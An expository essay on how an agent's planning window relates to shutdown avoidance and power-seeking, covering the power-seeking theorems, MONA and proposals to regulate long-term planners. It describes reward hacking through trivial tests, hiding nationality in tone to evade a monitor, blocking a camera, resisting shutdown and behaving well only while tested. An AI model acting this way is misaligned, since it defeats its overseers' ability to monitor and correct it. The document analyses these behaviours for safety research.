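All these figures concern failures to finish a task. Such failures are often harmless, and an agent can also finish a task by unsafe means. Task length also differs from the length of a run. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The total number of problems still matters for safety, because an agent with a 0.1% risk of an accident in each problem has a 63% chance of at least one accident over the thousand.

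## Do longer windows make an agent seek more power, and does a short window prevent it?

An agent that is shut down loses the rewards it would have collected afterwards, but when planning it counts only the rewards that fall within its window. Agents with longer windows should therefore avoid shutdown more often.

An agent chooses between two actions. One leads to shutdown, a final state that it can never leave. The other leads to a junction that gives no reward, and from there the agent moves to one of three other final states. Each of the four final states gives a fixed reward at every step. Nobody knows what the agent will value, so the four rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. Shutdown can have a high reward too, because stopping is the best way to achieve some goals, such as saving electricity.

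Let X be the reward for shutdown and M the highest of the other three. Over a window of N steps, shutdown is worth NX and the junction is worth (N − 1)M, because the first step there pays nothing. The agent avoids shutdown if X is less than M(N − 1)/N. Since X is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance of this for a given M is M(N − 1)/N. The highest of three such random numbers is 3/4 on average, so

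$$P(\text{agent avoids shutdown}) = \frac{3}{4}\cdot\frac{N-1}{N}$$

| Window | Avoids shutdown if the junction pays nothing | Avoids shutdown if the junction also pays a random reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 50% |
| 2 | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 50% | 66.7% |
| 10 | 67.5% | 72.5% |
| 100 | 74.3% | 74.8% |

Each agent changes its choice at most once as its window grows. An agent with X = 0.6 and M = 0.8 accepts shutdown for windows of up to three steps, is indifferent at four, and avoids shutdown at five or more. The share of agents that would still switch at a window longer than N is 0.75/N, or 1% when N = 75.

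Adding final states makes little difference to an agent with a short window. With 1,000 final states beyond the junction instead of three, an agent with a two-step window still avoids shutdown just under half the time, while one with a 100-step window avoids it 98.9% of the time. Lengthening the route without reward makes the agent avoid shutdown less often. If the three final states are ten steps away, the agent always accepts shutdown with a window of ten steps or fewer, and it needs a 30-step window to avoid shutdown half the time.

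The last column of the table shows that a short window favours whichever option gives reward soonest, whether or not that is shutdown. If the junction is as likely as shutdown to give a high reward, an agent that looks one step ahead is equally likely to choose either.

### What the general theorems prove

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines an agent's power in a state as how well it could do from there per step, averaged over many possible reward functions and leaving out the reward of the state itself. In the small case, shutdown has a power of 1/2 and the junction 3/4 at every discount factor γ. But the share of agents for which the junction is the better choice is 0.75γ, so it rises with γ, as it does with the window.

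Their general results also depend on the discount factor. At γ = 0, if every state's reward comes from the same distribution, the agent has no tendency to seek power, because each next state is equally likely to have the highest reward. *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems* limits this result to deterministic environments. If one branch contains a copy of everything in the other and more, the larger branch is optimal for more reward functions at every discount factor between 0 and 1. If the agent maximises its average reward, it tends to head for the larger set of final states, however long it takes to get there.

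The small case shows why the last result doesn't depend on uniform random rewards. For an agent that maximises its average reward, only the final state matters. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four final states in 24 orders. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them, so avoiding it is optimal in the other 18. Turner and colleagues use this kind of symmetry to define "most reward functions" precisely.

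Turner's blog post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* applies the idea to noughts and crosses, with random rewards for the final positions. In one position, five of the six available moves end the game, and the sixth keeps five other endings reachable. If the player cares enough about the future, the sixth move is best for half of all reward functions, and each of the other five is best for a tenth.

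Power also depends on how far ahead one looks. In the post's example, two housemates agree that one will pick today's ice cream shop and the other will decide where they live next year. As a numerical example, suppose one state offers the best of four random rewards at the next step and a single fixed reward at every step after that. Another offers a single reward at the next step and then the better of two final states. On average, the first state is worth 0.8 at the next step and 0.5 at each later step, while the second is worth 0.5 and then 0.67, so the first gives more power over one or two steps and the second over three or more.

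The steps that most affect a far-sighted agent's power are those it can't undo. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move back and forth between two states in one step, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the power of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 when γ = 0.99.

This doesn't mean that agents keep accumulating power forever. In the small case, the agent gives up its choice as soon as it leaves the junction. The tendency also has exceptions. In one example in the post, where rewards come from a skewed distribution, about 91% of reward functions favour the branch with fewer choices.

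### Optimal agents and trained agents

The theorems describe agents that choose perfectly for a given reward function. Developers instead train a network, and reward strengthens whatever behaviour came before it. This doesn't guarantee that the trained network will have reward as its goal. In a note added in 2023, Turner called the post correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", because it gives an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do.

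Turner and Tadepalli (2022) offer a partial reply in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They grant that trained agents needn't be even roughly optimal, and replace optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. A decision-making method is retargetable if changing some setting, such as the reward function, can redirect it from one outcome to another. Suppose an agent compares two of the four final states, chosen at random, and heads for the better one. It often misses the best state, but averaged over random rewards it still ends in shutdown only a quarter of the time, because its method treats all four states alike.

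An agent that picks a final state at random also avoids shutdown three times out of four, so it shows the same statistical tendency even though it isn't seeking anything. The tendency becomes worrying when an agent is also good at getting what it aims for. Turner (2022) adds in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that the more power is at stake, the larger the share of settings that lead to power-seeking.

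The reply also assumes that training was about as likely to produce an agent that heads for one outcome as for any other. If developers train an agent specifically to accept shutdown, and the training works, we learn little about that agent by counting possible reward functions. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* examines how far such theorems support the claim that AI may soon threaten humanity's existence. That claim goes far beyond the theorems. An agent that prefers three final states to one is keeping its options open, but whether that harms anyone depends on facts about the world that the theorems leave out.

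### Short windows can make agents reckless

Shutdown can happen without anyone choosing it, as when a company goes bankrupt or a robot's battery runs down. In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) study agents with a budget that rises and falls with their rewards. When the budget reaches zero, the agent has to stop, and it bears no loss beyond what it had left.

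In their example, an AI assistant tries to keep a user satisfied. The user's satisfaction so far is the budget, and the user leaves if it runs out. At each round the assistant can do one of three things:

| Action | Possible results | Average reward with an ample budget | Average reward with a budget of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | always +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Give a moderate answer | +10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
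| Give an extreme answer | +10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

With an ample budget, the moderate answer is best. But an assistant with a budget of 10 can't lose more than 10, so a disaster is no worse for it than an ordinary failure. If only one round remains, it gives the extreme answer, and if that leads to disaster, the user bears the whole loss of 100.

With many rounds left, the assistant has more to lose if it has to stop. Jarne Ornia and colleagues find that it no longer chooses the risky action once the number of rounds left passes a threshold somewhere between 100 and 200. A rough calculation agrees. With 200 rounds left, worth about 7 each, a 5% risk of having to stop means an expected loss of about 70. Asking for more detail eleven times, which brings the budget above 20, gives up about 6 per round compared with the moderate answer, or 66 in total. With 100 rounds left, the expected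 loss from the same risk is only about 35, so the gamble is worth taking.

Their theorems follow the same pattern. Agents with large budgets maximise their average reward. Agents with small budgets take risks when little time remains and try to survive when much time remains. A long window therefore encourages self-preservation, while a short one can encourage the agent to take risks whose losses fall on other people.

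A larger penalty doesn't stop the gambling. If the penalty for the worst outcome were 1,000 instead of 100, the assistant would still lose at most 10. The designer has to reward an action that can't lead to that outcome, which here means making a neutral result worth more than 9. If every action could lead to the worst outcome, changing the rewards can't guarantee that the assistant avoids it. All these results assume a single resource and an agent that plans perfectly with a correct model.

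### Agents with a deliberately short window

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, proposes a short planning window of N steps as a safety feature and expects three benefits. The agent never develops new capabilities that would benefit it only after N steps, which makes its actions easier for people to interpret. Mistakes in its reward function about the distant future have no immediate effect on safety. And if people had to fight the agent, they could exploit its short-sightedness.

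The first benefit applies to single investments but not to a series of them. Suppose an agent owns one machine that earns 0.6 per step and can buy more machines, or fractions of one, at a price of 1 per machine. With a two-step window, a new machine returns only 0.6 before the window ends, so the agent never buys any. With a three-step window, it returns 1.2, so the agent spends all its income on machines and plans to keep the income from the next two steps. At the next step, it makes the same plan. Although the agent never looks more than three steps ahead, its stock grows by 60% per step and reaches about 12,000 machines after 20 steps. Like the holder of the voucher, it never collects the profit it plans for.

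Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter (2020) combine a short horizon with a physical barrier in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*. Their boxed myopic agent works in a sealed room with a human operator and maximises only the reward of the current episode, which ends if the operator opens the door. The agent can still influence the outside world through the operator, but only after that episode's rewards are fixed. Under certain assumptions about how the agent learns, they prove that it eventually has no incentive to gain power outside the room. The proof doesn't rule out such an incentive earlier, because an agent that is still learning may have wrong beliefs about what affects its reward.

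### MONA: a short window with far-sighted approval

A purely short-sighted agent is often useless, because good work includes steps whose benefits come later. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) is meant to separate foresight from long-range optimisation. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) train an agent to maximise only the reward of its next action, but add a second reward based on an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. Filan (2025), introducing an interview with the MONA researcher David Lindner, describes this approval as a human's sense of whether actions are generally good.

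In model predictive control terms, this is a planner with a one-step window and a terminal reward set by the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the one-step agent is optimal if the approval equals the true value of the best possible future, just as a one-step planner with the right terminal cost steered the doubling system perfectly. The agent does at least as well as an expert if the approval instead reflects how well that expert would do from the next state.

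MONA targets reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. Some hacks need only one step, such as flattering a user, while others need several, with an early step that pays off only because of a later one. MONA is meant to remove the incentive for multi-step hacks, even if nobody can recognise them.

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. Another model scored whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem well. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for passing the tests also reinforced the way the model had written them. After about 500 training steps, the model typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only a list that was already sorted,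 and its code returned the list unchanged. Under MONA, the reward for passing the tests did not affect how the model learned to write them. The MONA model earned less of the measured reward but did much better on separate, high-quality tests. The researchers had told both models to be bad programmers, since the original model was already too good at such problems to improve much.

The second setting was a two-step loan decision. The model summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the summary alone. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the right answer every time, and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The model given ordinary training scored higher than this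 while almost never triggering a monitor for mentions of nationality. It had learned to describe the same facts in a more negative tone for English applicants than for Welsh ones. When the researchers switched only the nationality, its performance fell sharply. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and the switch did not affect its performance.

The researchers once accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the ordinary model still hid the information in its tone, so the monitor's penalty didn't cause the hiding. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

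The third setting, Camera Dropbox, varied the window's length. An agent on a four-by-four grid earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. The designers want only one box in the hole, so a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent can push in both boxes if it first blocks the camera with one of them. With accurate approval, a one-step agent pushed in one box as intended, and agents with longer windows blocked the camera more often. With inaccurate approval, the agent needed a longer window to do the task well. Longer windows remained safe when blocking the camera took more boxes, and so more steps, but in practice nobody knows in advance how many steps the shortest hack takes.

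MONA also removed a hack that an agent had already learned. When the researchers started training with an agent that always blocked the camera, it learned the intended behaviour about as quickly as a new agent did.

### A longer window isn't always worse

Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which looking further ahead lowers the total reward. An agent chooses between two three-step paths. The upper path gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and the lower path gives −1, 10 and −100. A one-step planner compares 1 with −1, takes the upper path and ends with 91. A two-step planner compares −9 with 9, takes the lower path and ends with −91.

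An agent with a window of M steps can also carry out a hack that takes longer than M steps, if the preparation happens to earn reward by itself. The agent then only has to notice the hack once the remaining steps fit within its window. Farquhar and colleagues therefore can't prove in general that a short window rules out long hacks. They argue that an agent is much less likely to find one by chance than by deliberate search.

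### A later test with learned approval

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, studies approval that comes from a trained model instead of an exact calculation. Heath trained classifiers to estimate how likely an action was to belong to the intended behaviour and how likely it was to belong to the hack, and used the difference between the two estimates as approval. The first two rows of the table come from data that the MONA researchers released, not from a new run.

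| Training | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Behaves as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (best run) | 0% | 11.9% |

The last row is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that rarely pushes a box into the hole has little chance to cheat. That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most settings only once. Longer training might make the agent competent, or the hack might return.

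### Where the foresight comes from

A one-step window limits the agent's own planning, but the overseer's approval brings back longer-term aims. In the shutdown example, suppose the overseer scores both actions by what they would earn over the next 100 steps. An agent that looks one step ahead and follows this score avoids shutdown 74% of the time, as an agent with a 100-step window does, because its choice now depends on the overseer's window. If the overseer approves of gaining resources or avoiding interruption, the agent learns to do so.

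Farquhar and colleagues accept this because they want the agent to follow only plans that a person understands and endorses. They rank ways of producing approval from safer to riskier. In the safest, the overseer predicts whether an action would help in a plan the overseer could carry out personally. In riskier versions, the overseer predicts the action's value without knowing exactly how the agent will continue, or asks a prediction market. In the riskiest, the overseer lets the agent finish the task and scores the result, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

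The loan experiment shows how easily approval can go wrong. The researchers scored each summary by whether a second model, which was no longer being trained, made the right decision from it. The agent soon learned to convey nationality through its tone, and the second model acted on it. The agent's one-step window didn't prevent this, because the score already included the result of the second step. An agent trained with MONA also has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action, so MONA still needs another defence against hacks within a single step.

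The designer chooses how much an agent can do in a single step. A one-step window is very short if a step is a single message, but if a step is a week of unsupervised work, the agent can do a great deal of planning within it. Farquhar and colleagues recommend steps well below the size at which one step could do unacceptable harm, and note that nobody knows how small that is for a strongly superhuman agent.

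### Short-sighted training and short-sighted goals

Richard Ngo (2020) objects that short-sighted training may not produce a short-sighted agent. Models trained only to predict the next word still write coherent paragraphs, and a model can learn to plan within its own reasoning even if training never rewards an earlier step for its later results. Farquhar and colleagues concede part of this. MONA removes a reason for multi-step hacks, but if developers succeed in giving a model a character, the model may pursue aims that its training rewards never encouraged.

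The same objection applies to the power-seeking theorems. If training rewards don't determine what an agent wants, we can't infer from theorems about optimal agents that a trained agent will seek power, or from short-horizon rewards that it won't. A defender of MONA therefore can't use rewards to explain why ordinary training is dangerous and then ignore the gap between rewards and goals when judging MONA. They must argue that rewards at least influence what an agent learns, so removing the reward for long-range schemes makes those schemes less likely. The experiments support this claim in small, deliberately simple cases.

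In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith points to another weakness. Training that rewards an agent only within an episode limits its incentives to the length of that episode, so a longer episode gives the agent more time to benefit from gaining power. In an episode of three steps, for example, the agent that buys machines buys them once and then keeps its income. In an episode of 20 steps, it buys at each of the first 18 and finishes with about 4,700 machines. An agent whose episodes last for months may have much the same reasons to gain power as one with no time limit.

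Customers also want agents that finish long tasks, and developers usually train for this by counting the final result in full, however late it comes. MONA gives up some of that performance. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that it could have found AlphaGo's "Move 37", whose value surprised the best human players. They present MONA as a method for agents whose plans people can no longer check. Because of the lost performance, they didn't recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose hacks developers could still detect and correct. A company that adopts MONA before its competitors do would give up performance that they keep, which is one argument for regulation.

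### The case against building long-term planners

Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt and colleagues argue in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Science, 2024) that governments should not allow anyone to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. An agent that maximises reward over a long period gains by securing the source of its reward and preventing people from interfering, and a sufficiently capable agent might succeed.

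They also argue that nobody can test such an agent safely. If a test gives the agent a real chance to escape human control, the test itself is dangerous. If it doesn't, a capable agent may notice and behave well until it has one.

A longer window can even help an agent pass a test. Suppose a test lasts ten steps. During the test, the agent can take a forbidden reward of 5, after which the tester shuts it down. If it passes, it can then earn 1 per step by forbidden means that nobody will notice. With a window of 14 steps, waiting is worth only 4, so the agent takes the 5 and fails. With a window of 16 steps, waiting is worth 6, so the agent behaves throughout the test. The tester would therefore approve the agent with the longer window, even though it is the more dangerous of the two. This problem is separate from the one in the previous section, where the risk rose with the length of a run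 even if the agent didn't take being tested into account.

Since tests can't settle the matter, Cohen and colleagues want regulators to act before anyone builds such an agent. They propose controls on the resources needed to produce one, along with reporting requirements for developers.

One difficulty is deciding which agents the rule covers, because a regulator can't tell from a trained network how long the agent's planning window is. A short window also doesn't guarantee that an agent won't seek power. The agent that bought 12,000 machines had a window of three steps. Limits on computing resources are easier to enforce, but they also affect systems that don't plan far ahead.

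Critics can also question the premise that the agent maximises reward, for the same reasons that apply to the power-seeking theorems. That weakens the prediction that such an agent will seize control, but it doesn't make the tests reliable, because an agent with any long-term goal that conflicts with its overseers' wishes has a reason to behave well while they are watching.

The dilemma applies to tests of behaviour. A proof that the agent can't leave a safe set of states would avoid it, but such a proof isn't feasible for an agent that deals with people and the internet. Researchers may also learn something by examining the network's internal workings, though they would have to show that they hadn't missed a hidden plan.

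The philosopher Elliott Thornley suggests changing the agent's preferences instead of its window. Thornley's agent prefers more reward to less when it compares two lives of the same length, but has no preference between lives of different lengths. It can therefore plan a long project well if it expects to run long enough. In the shutdown example, suppose shutdown ends the agent's life after one step and the junction leads to a life of 100 steps. An ordinary long-term planner would give up some reward to make the longer life more likely. Thornley argues that an agent with no preference between the two would not give up any reward to change their probabilities, and so would have no reason to resist shutdown. The remaining problem is to train an agent that really has these preferences and keeps them in situations it did not encounter in training.
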